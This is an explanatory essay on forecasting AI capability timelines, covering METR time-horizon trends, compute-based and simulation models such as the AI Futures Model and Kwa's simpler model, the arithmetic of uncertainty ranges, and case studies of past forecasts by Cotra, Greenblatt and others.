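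A defender could say that another breakthrough arrived in time. The model allows for this, but then it gives no forecast unless someone can predict breakthroughs. A version of the paper for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed.

METR's method also uses an S-shaped curve, which relates an AI system's success rate to task length. A METR employee, speaking personally, rejected the idea that this curve produces the exponential trend. The employee said the trend arises because METR's tasks are spread roughly evenly over the logarithm of their length and models' scores on them rise at a roughly steady rate.

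A forecast based on computing power does not need to assume a ceiling. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that horizons depend on training compute and algorithms, and that spending on compute also improves the algorithms. Compute and horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, and from this they derive that the growth rate of horizons must be proportional to that of compute.

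If compute growth slows from fourfold to twofold a year, compute doubles once a year instead of twice, and the horizon's doubling time rises from 3.6 months to 7.2. If compute grows only 1.4-fold a year, the horizon takes about 14 months to double, and a work-year horizon is nearly seven years away instead of 20 months. The paper's seven-year delay comes from this slower growth and doesn't require progress to stop.

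The assumption that better algorithms need growing compute is the weak point. It rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* reports that compute and horizons had both historically grown three- to fourfold a year. It argues that progress sped up in 2024 and 2025 without faster compute growth, which suggests that the link between them is looser than strict proportionality. A looser link would reduce the effect of a compute slowdown but not eliminate it. The post expects compute growth to slow after 2030, when further expansion would cost trillions of dollars.

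### What a temporary burst leaves behind

When fast growth ends, the ground it gained remains. Suppose horizons double every F months for a period of D months, after which they return to their usual pace of S months per doubling. Every later threshold comes earlier by

D × (S/F − 1) months.

The formula gives a saving of 24 months for the two-year burst described earlier, which left horizons about ten times longer, because any burst at twice the usual pace saves as much time as it lasts.

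The next table shows what happens if today's pace lasts one more year and then gives way to the 7-month pace.

| Threshold | 3.6 months throughout | 3.6 months for a year, then 7 | 7 months from now on |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work-month | 7 months | 7 months | 14 months |
| One work-year | 20 months | 28 months | 40 months |
| Ten work-years | 32 months | 51 months | 63 months |
| A hundred work-years | 44 months | 75 months | 86 months |

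The extra year of fast growth brings every threshold after the first forward by just over 11 months compared with an immediate slowdown. A forecaster who expects the fast pace to continue predicts the work-year threshold 8 months too early and the hundred-work-year threshold 31 months too early.

A single strong model can look like a burst. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have used more training compute than Anthropic's trend would predict. If so, later models would improve more slowly as compute returned to the trend. The evidence is thin, because the compute figure is a guess and would be about normal for the industry as a whole. If a strong model is a one-time jump, it shifts all later forecast dates equally, but if it marks the start of faster growth, it shifts distant dates most.

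### Anthropic's acceleration in 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on whether the pace has changed again. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal data and held about fifteen interviews from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their main public measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

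*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the interval accounts for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. Other assumptions about how difficulty is distributed across tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

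If growth in time horizons sped up by the same factor from its current doubling time of 3.6 months, the 20-month wait for a work-year horizon would fall to 18 months for a factor of 1.1, 15 months for 1.4, 11 months for 1.9 and 7 months for 2.9. But the 3.6-month figure already includes part of any speed-up since October 2025.

Adding Anthropic's internal models to the public ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it much harder to argue that Mythos Preview was a one-off jump and that the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz writes that one could make that argument from public models alone. However, an unusually slow period for Anthropic before late 2025 could exaggerate the later speed-up. The METR team judged overall that the pace had about doubled, though not unanimously.

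The cause of the acceleration matters for forecasts, because AI's help with research should increase as AI improves, while a burst of hiring need not repeat. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is now twice as fast as before, that guess implies it would be about 1.2 times as fast without AI's help. METR thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, but was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

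The interviewees gave different explanations. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR gave these answers little weight because staff had answered with little deliberation. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up a training run that everyone has to wait for.

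*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because the evidence Anthropic redacted includes, according to Bot Mutiny, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and internal forecasts. Anthropic said it redacted information that could help competitors speed up. The same information would help a forecaster judge whether doublings will keep getting shorter, so the public version is much stronger evidence for a faster current pace than for any value of d.

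### Why the past fits several curves

A gently bending curve looks almost straight over a short stretch. Suppose the last six doublings took 32 months, the first taking 6.8 months and each later one 10% less time than the one before. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of the seven horizons is within about 21% of every horizon, well inside the factor-of-two uncertainty that METR's horizons often have. The line implies a doubling time of 5.3 months, so ten more doublings would take 53 months. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the last, they would take 23 months.

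Moss found the same problem in METR's real data. The four models in that analysis had the same assumptions about tasks but different paths for ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. In the linear model, ability rises steadily, which means exponential growth in the horizon. The quadratic model speeds up, the power-law model can speed up or slow down, and the saturating model has a ceiling. All four predicted held-out results about equally well. Their average dates for a 50% success rate, with 95% intervals, were:

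| Path | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – October 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 – October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 – March 2032) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 – January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 – January 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic models differ by 10 months on the nearer threshold and by 31 months on the further one. Each interval assumes that its model's path is correct, so none covers the uncertainty about which path is correct. Moss also tried a model in which the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The data hardly changed the range of dates assumed at the start, so they contained almost no information about when that would happen.

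Moss's results also show that the delay caused by a level error depends on how ability grows. An 80% horizon can refer to a task of average difficulty for its length or to a random task of that length. The random-task horizon is much shorter, because some tasks are far harder than average. With linear growth in ability, switching to the random-task definition delays both thresholds by 20 months. With quadratic growth, it delays the one-month threshold by 11 months and the 125-year threshold by 10.

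A METR researcher objected that Moss had left out the models from before 2023, and guessed that a steady exponential and a slightly accelerating power law would best fit the whole period since 2019. After Moss added the earlier models, the four paths still fitted about equally well, although no single smooth curve fitted the change of pace around 2024 well.

That change could be a switch from one straight line to another. Epoch AI found that three capability measures were best described by one line for models without reasoning training and another for models with it. The line for reasoning-trained models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. But for any one measure, several accelerating curves fit nearly as well. Of the two, only an accelerating curve could lead to an infinite horizon.

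The definition of the horizon can also change the shape of the growth curve. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes measuring the task length at which AI is as reliable as METR's human testers, instead of fixing the success rate at 50%. This horizon has risen more steeply and gives more support to superexponential growth.

More measurements will help, but slowly. From a 40-hour horizon, the three paths at the start of this section would lead to the following horizons:

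| Path | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% longer | 320 hours | 0.8 work-years |
| Constant | 400 hours | 2 work-years |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 580 hours | 28 work-years |

After one year, the highest figure is 1.8 times the lowest, a gap within METR's usual measurement error. After two years, it is more than 30 times the lowest.

In the meantime, forecasters could learn more from evidence about causes. If compute growth slows and horizon growth slows in proportion, that would support Whitfill and colleagues. If horizons keep growing at the same rate despite slower compute growth, software progress must be making up the difference. Several more Anthropic models on the steeper AECI line would be evidence against a one-off jump, especially if METR dated the models by when employees first used them rather than by public release.

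The most direct test would be to measure the horizons after two years, but that requires knowing how long people take to complete very long tasks. A person needs about two years to complete a two-work-year task, so METR would have to start timing people now.

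## From uncertain inputs to a range of dates

Forecasters rarely know how large their errors are, so they can't simply correct for them. Instead, they often give the dates by which they think AI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of reaching the threshold. These dates are the 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles. In most forecasts of AI milestones, the range extends much further after the median than before it, partly because of how people judge the evidence and partly because of the arithmetic.

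### Why slow growth stretches the range

The wait until a threshold is the gap in doublings divided by the number of doublings a year. Growth that is slower than expected therefore delays the date by more than growth that is faster by the same amount brings it forward. Adding one doubling to the gap, however, delays the date by as much as removing one brings it forward.

The next table gives the wait in years for each combination of three gaps and three growth rates. The middle gap, 7 doublings, is about the distance from a 16-hour time horizon to a work-year. The shortest and longest gaps show the effect of a tenfold error in the level, in either direction. The growth rates correspond to doubling times of 3.6, 4.8 and 7 months.

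| Gap | 3.33 doublings a year | 2.5 doublings a year | 1.71 doublings a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7 doublings | 1.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 doublings | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 10.3 doublings | 3.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |

If all nine cases are equally likely, the median wait is 2.8 years and the mean is 3.0. The earliest case comes 1.7 years before the median and the latest 3.2 years after it.

The mean wait is longer than the wait at the average growth rate, which is also 2.8 years. This happens whenever the growth rate is uncertain, because slow cases add more time than fast cases save. For modest uncertainty,

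average wait ≈ (gap / average rate) × (1 + c²),

where c is the standard deviation of the rate divided by its average. Here c is 0.26, which adds 7%. Doubling the spread would add roughly four times as much.

Most measured errors in the time horizon are closer to twofold than tenfold. A twofold error changes the gap by one doubling. For gaps of 6, 7 and 8 doublings, the wait ranges from 1.8 to 4.7 years, and most of that range comes from uncertainty in the growth rate.

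Whether the range of dates is lopsided depends on what the forecaster is unsure about. Someone who estimates a doubling time of 5 months, give or take 1.5, gets a symmetric range, because the wait is the gap in doublings multiplied by the doubling time. But forecasters usually get their growth rate from a fitted line, and errors in the line's slope are about equally likely in either direction. This symmetric uncertainty about the slope makes the range of dates lopsided.

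### When the range has no upper end

If the data can't rule out zero growth, the range of forecast dates has no upper limit. Fieller's theorem gives the general version of this result, for the ratio of two uncertain estimates.

Suppose the gap has a 95% margin of error of E doublings and the growth rate has one of e doublings a year, with independent, normally distributed errors. If the wait is really t years, then the true gap equals the true rate times t, and the estimates should differ from this only by error. A wait of t years therefore belongs in the 95% range if

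(gap − rate × t)² ≤ E² + (e × t)².

When t is very large, only the t² terms matter, and the condition becomes rate ≤ e. So if the margin of error e is at least as large as the rate, every late date stays in the range. The table uses a gap of 7 doublings with a margin of 3.3.

| Growth rate (doublings a year) | Earliest date in the range | Latest date in the range |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 ± 0.8 | 1.4 years | 4.8 years |
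| 2.5 ± 2.0 | 1.2 years | 14 years |
| 2.5 ± 2.4 | 1.1 years | 70 years |
| 2.5 ± 2.5 | 1.1 years | no limit |

As the low end of the growth-rate interval approaches zero, the late end of the date range moves later without limit, while the early end hardly moves. METR's data from 2023 onwards give a doubling time of 107 to 161 days, or 2.3 to 3.4 doublings a year, which is well above zero. An interval estimated from a short window can easily include zero. In the earlier example of three models released over six months, raising the typical measurement error from a factor of 1.4 to a factor of 1.5 would put zero growth inside the 95% interval.

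Growth could also stop, however steady it has been. A forecaster who thinks there is a 15% chance that AI never reaches the threshold can't give a 90th percentile date, and the average wait is infinite. The median still exists, but it moves to the date that would otherwise have been the 59th percentile. Percentiles are therefore more useful than averages for summarising AI forecasts.

### How forecast errors grew for other technologies

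Even a forecaster who knows the average growth rate exactly will miss, because progress is uneven. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured how quickly such misses build up in forecasts of technology costs. Their model is a random walk with drift,

y(this year) = y(last year) + μ + shock,

where y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and the shocks are random with a typical size of K. In an ordinary trend model, an unusually good year has no lasting effect and costs return to the line. In a random walk, the next year starts from wherever the good year ended.

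To forecast τ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond start from the latest cost and extend the average yearly change over the previous m years. Leaving aside the extra uncertainty from having to estimate K, the typical error is

K × √(τ + τ²/m).

The first term under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast, and the second comes from misjudging the drift. The two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the period the data cover. With five years of data, the typical error is 1.1K after one year, 3.2K after five, 5.5K after ten and 10K after twenty.

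Farmer and Lafond tested this on yearly data for 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, many industrial chemicals and milk. From each past date, they forecast up to 20 years ahead using only the data available by then, and compared the resulting 6,391 forecasts with what happened. Errors grew the further ahead the forecast, in the way the formula predicts, but the mean squared error was about twice as large as predicted. The formula assumes each year's shock is independent, but good years tended to follow good years. Once the model allowed for that, it matched the errors well.

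Costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than predicted in forecasts beyond 11 years. Forecasts improved with more history, up to the 16 years that Farmer and Lafond tested in detail. This is evidence against fitting AI trends only to data from 2024 onwards, though AI progress appears to have changed pace around that year, which is a reason to make an exception.

The method doesn't fit AI forecasting well. It starts from the latest value and estimates the drift from only the first and last points, because the values in between cancel out. This makes sense if the latest value is accurate, but METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Much of any difference between its measured and expected horizon could therefore be measurement error, which doesn't carry over to the next model. A trend line handles this noise better.

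AI also improves much faster than any technology in the data. The fastest was DNA sequencing, whose cost fell about 2.3-fold a year, while time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year. Farmer and Lafond found that faster-improving technologies were less predictable, with K rising by about 0.76 for every unit of growth on a natural-logarithm scale. If K is proportional to growth, the error in the date doesn't depend on how fast the technology improves. With five years of data, a date two years ahead would then typically be wrong by about 1.3 years for any technology.

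Time horizons seem to grow more steadily than this. Extending the relation to tenfold growth gives typical yearly shocks of about a factor of six. But horizons doubled about 2.5 times a year between March 2023 and November 2026, and 2.9 times in the last year of that period, so growth in that year was only about 1.3 times the average. A few years of data can't rule out large shocks, though, and such shocks did occur among the 53 technologies.

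### Simulating thousands of futures

A random walk follows a single trend, while the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is also meant to represent the causes of progress. It has many interacting inputs, so no simple formula gives the range of dates, and the project uses Monte Carlo simulation instead. A program draws a value for each uncertain input from a distribution of plausible values, calculates when AI reaches the milestone, and repeats this many times. The 10th percentile is the date by which a tenth of the simulated futures have reached the milestone.

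In each simulated future, AI automates a growing share of coding. This speeds up research on AI software and so raises effective compute, which lets AI automate more coding. The model also includes limits on this feedback loop, such as slower growth in chips and staff.

The program then needs to know how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project has estimated this in three ways:

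- From time horizons, by extrapolating METR's measurements to the horizon an Automated Coder would need.
- From revenue, by relating the leading AI company's revenue to its ECI score and guessing how much it would earn when the milestone arrives.
- From coding uplift, by using today's uplift and its doubling time to work out how quickly AI is taking over coding tasks.

The uplift method is a fuller version of the three-parameter model that gave a date of May 2028. It uses an S-shaped curve to relate effective compute to the share of coding tasks that AI can do. The curve levels off above 100%, because otherwise people would always do some coding task better than AI. As a result, the doubling time gets shorter as the milestone approaches.

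Each forecaster combines the methods by giving them weights and drawing simulated futures from each method in proportion to its weight. This preserves disagreement between the methods, which averaging their dates would hide. If two equally weighted methods give 2028 and 2032, the combined forecast gives each year a 50% chance, whereas averaging would give 2030, a year that neither method supports.

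All three authors trust the uplift method the most. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project post, the project's website lists its weight in Kokotajlo's forecast as 49.9%. By itself, the method put the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for Automated Coder at November 2026, October 2027 and May 2031.

### The August 2026 ranges

After combining the methods and making their own adjustments, Lifland and colleagues published these dates for Automated Coder in August 2026:

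| Forecaster | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The forecasters revised their forecasts in November, but the August ranges still show how the method works. The 10th percentiles are five months apart, the medians just over two years, and the 90th percentiles 40 years.

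Kokotajlo's dates are about 5, 15 and 44 months after August 2026. Each wait is about three times the one before, so the range is nearly symmetric in ratios, though lopsided in months. A lognormal distribution is also symmetric in ratios, and fitting one to these dates puts the most likely arrival time about 7 months away, the median at 15 months and the average at 21. The chance of arrival before the most likely time is only about 20%.

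Readers often confuse the most likely year with the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) set *AI 2027* in the year they then considered most likely for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. Seven months after publication, they added a note explaining this "to prevent misunderstandings".

The other two ranges are more lopsided. Lifland's 90th percentile is about 13 times as far away as the median, and Halstead's is about 10 times as far. Much of the length of these tails comes from judgement. Halstead's simulations gave a 70% chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but these figures seemed too confident to Halstead, who reduced them to 60% and 80%. Lifland moved the dates later to allow for mistakes in the model and for shortages of training data, which the model doesn't represent separately. In December 2025, for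 the same reasons, Lifland had moved the median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085.

October 2070 therefore means that Lifland leaves a 10% chance that something will keep Automated Coder from arriving for more than four decades. Nobody can say whether 2060 or 2090 would be a better figure. The 10th percentile and the median depend much more on measured trends than the 2070 date does.

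All of these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies are likely to slow it down deliberately, the dates should be later, especially at the late end of the range.

### A model with eight inputs

The AI Futures Model had 33 parameters in early 2026. Kwa thought that having so many made it hard to understand and sensitive to its assumptions, and built a model with eight parameters. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes the smaller model.

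In Kwa's model, people work only on the research tasks that AI can't yet do. If AI has automated a fraction f of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − f) times as much human labour. Kwa estimated that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which makes labour 1.33 to 2 times as effective. At 99%, the figure is 100. Research output is

(L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ,

where L is the number of researchers, C is computing power, and the exponents α and ζ set how much each contributes. Research makes AI software more efficient, which increases effective compute, and f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows.

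The results depend mostly on two inputs. One is the exponent β, which represents how quickly software improvements get harder to find. Once software has become ten times as efficient, keeping it improving at the same percentage rate takes twice as much research output as before if β is 0.3, and ten times as much if β is 1. Kwa allowed any value of β in this range.

The other is how much effective compute it takes to automate more tasks. Under Kwa's assumptions, going from 50% to 73% automation takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much. On the same curve, going from 50% to 99% takes between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much, or 10 to 28 doublings. Effective compute was growing 13-fold a year in January 2026, or 3.7 doublings a year. At that pace, going from 50% to 99% would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The disagreement about how AI progress turns into automation therefore spans 18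 doublings, far more than the 3.32 doublings from a tenfold error in the level.

The median date for 99% automation was in 2032. That is close to Lifland's adjusted median for Automated Coder two months earlier, although the milestones differ. Kwa concluded that the larger model's results were fairly robust to simplification. Kwa's model left out superexponential growth in time horizons, a separate benefit from AI's research judgement, and full automation, all of which could speed up progress.

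Kwa argued that any reasonable model would put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Lifland's and Halstead's forecasts include late dates in large part because progress might stall, so a model that excludes this possibility will have a narrower range. The distributions in Kwa's model also have hard limits, so no simulation uses values outside them. Kwa spent about 15 hours on the model and calls the inputs educated guesses, so its median is more useful as a check on the larger model than as a separate forecast.

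### When errors go together

Kwa's simulations draw each input independently, as the nine-case grid does. This can make the range much too narrow if the errors are related.

In the grid, the longest gap comes with the slowest growth in one case out of nine. If longer gaps always came with slower growth, only three cases would remain, with waits of 1.1, 2.8 and 6.0 years, and the chance of a six-year wait would rise from one in nine to one in three. If longer gaps always came with faster growth, the waits would be 2.2, 2.8 and 3.1 years. The same three gaps and three growth rates can therefore produce a range of nearly five years or of less than one, depending on how they are paired.

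For time horizons, the first pattern seems more likely. If METR has overestimated the newest models more than the older ones, the true gap is longer than it looks and the true growth slower. Similarly, Kwa's results put 99% automation beyond 2036 only if both of the main inputs are unfavourable. If each had a 10% chance of being that bad, the chance of both would be 1% if they were independent, but a common cause could raise it to as much as 10%. One possible cause is that the last research tasks are unusually hard, which might slow both automation and software progress.

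Separate methods can also make the same mistake. *AI Futures Model* authors were surprised that time horizons, revenue and uplift gave similar dates for Automated Coder, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result. But all three methods use the same simulation of AI research and the same projections of computing power, and the same people chose the thresholds. The authors acknowledge that they might have chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first. (Lifland did see the results of the simple uplift model before choosing the uplift inputs.)

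*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two ways of forecasting the costs of older technologies. One extends the trend over time, as Moore's law does, and the other uses Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods missed in the same direction and by a similar amount, so treating their agreement as independent confirmation would have led to overconfidence.

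### Models and judgement

Judgement decides much of the range, and the AI Futures Project admits that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses. It argues that an elaborate model is still useful because it makes the guesses visible, so readers can change the ones they reject and see which matter most. The project also believes that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone.

Judgement without a model can be very unstable. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, but the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some gap is reasonable, since companies need time to adopt new machines, but 69 years is hard to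 explain that way. In an older example from Farmer and Lafond, expert forecasts of the cost of US nuclear power were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades.

A detailed model can give a false sense of precision, because its range covers only the uncertainties that its builders included. When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in December 2025, the forecast for full coding automation moved about three to five years later, more because of changes in the modelling than because of new evidence. A range from either version would have left out this uncertainty about how to build the model.

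The three August forecasters share a model and much of the same evidence, yet their forecasts differ by two years at the median and by decades at the late end. This disagreement seems informative, as one reader of the post thought, though another found it odd that the three hadn't persuaded each other. All three had studied the question closely and still disagreed, so anyone who adopts only one of their ranges is probably overconfident. Giving the three forecasts equal weight puts the chance of Automated Coder by January 2030 at about two-thirds, compared with 50% for Lifland alone and almost 90% for Kokotajlo.

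### Planning with a wide range

Some dates within a wide range are better to plan around than others. Someone who planned only for Halstead's median of January 2029 would be unprepared for the 10% chance that Automated Coder arrives within five months, and would give up projects that only become useful later. Suppose a research programme starting in August 2026 would finish in January 2030 and be useful only if Automated Coder hadn't arrived by then. The chance of that is 40% on Halstead's forecast, 50% on Lifland's, and a little over 10% on Kokotajlo's. If the programme, when useful, is worth three times as much as the best quick alternative, it is the better choice on Halstead's and Lifland's forecasts but not on Kokotajlo's.

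Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, much as military planners prepare for a crisis without first agreeing on its probability. A scenario is worth planning for if it is plausible and would have serious consequences, even if it isn't the most likely one. They also want forecasters to estimate how the dates would change under different policies, because an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular decision would make it more or less likely.

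When a forecast's range is lopsided, with a long tail of late dates, the expected wait can grow as time passes without the event. In August 2026, Halstead's median date for an Automated Coder was January 2029, 29 months away. If that date passed without one and nothing else had changed, the new median would be the old 75th percentile. Halstead's figures of 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 place that at around late 2033, nearly five years later. The missed median wouldn't show that the original forecast was wrong, since half of all such medians should pass without the event.

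New evidence will arrive in the meantime, so Sarma and colleagues advise planners to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider. They suggest two: AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research.

The first of these shows why a planner has to define a trigger carefully. At the recent pace, METR's 50% time horizon would reach two working weeks in about March 2027. Adding the 14-to-16-month lag seen in OpenAI's delegated research would move the trigger to mid-2028, and requiring 80% reliability would move it later still.

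## How past forecasts went wrong

Several forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to compare with events. Most of the recent ones were wrong about the level, the threshold or the growth rate, so the earlier formulas can convert each error into months. Some older forecasts made the cruder mistake of treating exponential growth as linear.

### Exponential growth bias

People who extend a growing series by intuition usually guess far too low, which psychologists call exponential growth bias. In the classic experiments, published in 1975, Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people exponential series, as numbers or graphs, and asked them to estimate a later value without calculating. In one task, a pollution index stood at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in five successive years, and participants had to estimate its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the answer is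 roughly 22,000. It was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct value. Faster growth made the errors larger, and explaining exponential growth beforehand did not help.

An answer of 2,200 implies growth of 1.7-fold a year. Someone who expects that pace will put every later threshold almost twice as far away as it is, so the bias has the same effect as an error in the growth rate. Forecasters who calculate with logarithms avoid this bias, though they still have to choose a growth rate.

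### Fractional progress and 372 years

Between 2012 and 2017, the economist Robin Hanson asked AI researchers he knew how far their subfield had come towards human-level performance in the previous 20 years. They typically said 5% to 10%. At those rates, covering the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. The answers Hanson collected imply 372 years.

Linear extrapolation fails badly for anything that grows exponentially. METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 4 minutes in March 2023 to about 40 hours in November 2026, which is 2% of a 2,000-hour work-year. Extrapolating linearly from 2% in 44 months puts a work-year horizon 183 years after March 2023, but at one doubling every 3.6 months, it is 20 months after November 2026.

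The researchers may have had something like a logarithmic scale in mind, on which equal steps take equal time. The extrapolation would then assume that the inputs to AI research keep growing as before. Available computing power had grown about a thousandfold in the 20 years they were describing. Another 372 years at that pace would multiply it by 1000^(372/20), or about 10^56. A more careful calculation, based on the historical fall in hardware prices and 3.5% annual growth in the world economy, still gives 10^53. Starting from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, that much growth would allow a training run of 10^76 operations. This is far more computation than it took to evolve human intelligence, so it is hard to believe that AI needs so much.

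If no amount of computing power would be enough without new ideas, expecting a long wait might be justified, but the figure of 372 years still wouldn't be, because the researchers' 5% to 10% came during a period of thousandfold growth in computing power. The figure also depends heavily on who answers. The same method gave 36 years for all respondents to a larger survey in 2016, and 142 years for those who had spent at least 20 years in their subfield. Two-thirds of that survey's respondents said progress was speeding up, which a linear extrapolation ignores.

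### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

Recent forecasters have mostly avoided these mistakes. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for the year on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. Her median forecast for the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of December was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

The longest horizon at the time was about 5 hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra later explained that she started from the long-run doubling time of about 7 months and rounded it to two doublings a year, which gives 20 hours. The unrounded doubling time of 212 days gives 16.4 hours. She then raised her median to 24 hours in case the faster recent trend was real. Going from 5 hours to 24 in twelve months implies a doubling time of 5.3 months.

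Five weeks after the forecast, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours. It lowered the estimate to about 12 hours in March, after finding that it had mistakenly used a penalised regression to fit its success curves (METR, 2026). At a 3.6-month doubling time, that correction equals one month of growth. METR added GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to its tracker in April, and an early version of Mythos Preview in May, with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The 40 hours that Faisal reported in November come from newer tasks.

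If the horizon grew steadily from 5.3 hours in November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out, to 40 a year later, it passed 24 hours in about August 2026. Cotra's median was therefore between four and five months late. The error has three parts:

- The doubling time was 4.1 months, not 5.3, which accounts for about two and a half months.
- She counted from the beginning of January, although Opus 4.5 had come out on 24 November. This mistake, which she noticed herself, accounts for just over a month.
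- Opus 4.5's horizon was 5.3 hours on METR's enlarged suite, not 5, which accounts for about half a month.

Cotra's growth-rate error came from using the previous seven years' growth to forecast the next year. She concluded that she should probably have used the previous year's growth instead. METR's doubling time of 118 days, calculated from 2024 onwards, would have given a forecast of 43 hours, and the 3.5-month doubling time of 2025 would have given 54 hours.

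Her range did better than her median. An outcome of about 40 hours is at her 80th percentile, and outcomes at least that high should happen one time in five, so calling the forecast a failure on that evidence would be unfair.

In March 2026, Cotra wrote that her forecasts already felt "much too conservative", and guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year if METR could measure them. That guess looks three to four months too early, because a horizon of 40 hours in November that doubles every 3.6 months would reach 100 hours in about April 2027.

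Starting from Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon and doubling every 3.5 months gives Cotra's March guess. Cotra had underestimated the growth rate in January. The rate in March was reasonable, but the starting point was probably too high. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice the horizon, and the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extended down to 5.3 hours. Starting from the trend line instead would have removed part of the error.

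She had also missed in both directions a year earlier, in December 2024, when she forecast benchmark scores for the end of 2025. She overestimated nearly all of them but underestimated FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics. The best score on that test jumped from about 2% to 24% about a week after her forecast.

At the same time, she underestimated AI companies' revenue. She expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to grow from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. The $4.5 billion came from the survey she was answering, and a friend of hers later put the true figure at about $6.4 billion. If the friend is right, the low starting value explains about 60% of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale, and her underestimate of the growth rate explains the rest. Together, the two errors made the forecast about four and a half months late.

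### Two more misses

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen fairly good arguments for very rapid progress in 2025, as companies scaled up reinforcement learning. In that case, AI might have reached an 8-hour horizon by August, but the best model, GPT-5, reached only 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt calculated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. He concluded that progress was somewhat, but not much, faster than before.

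AI passed 8 hours between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the fast scenario was three to six months early. Greenblatt had treated that scenario as a serious possibility rather than his central forecast, so the miss wasn't necessarily a mistake on his part.

Another forecast was off by much more, but it underestimated progress. It concerned the time horizon for tasks that a model does without first writing out any reasoning. Using data from 2019 to April 2026, researchers made a median prediction that this horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts that model's horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. Even the bottom of that range is about two years ahead of the prediction.

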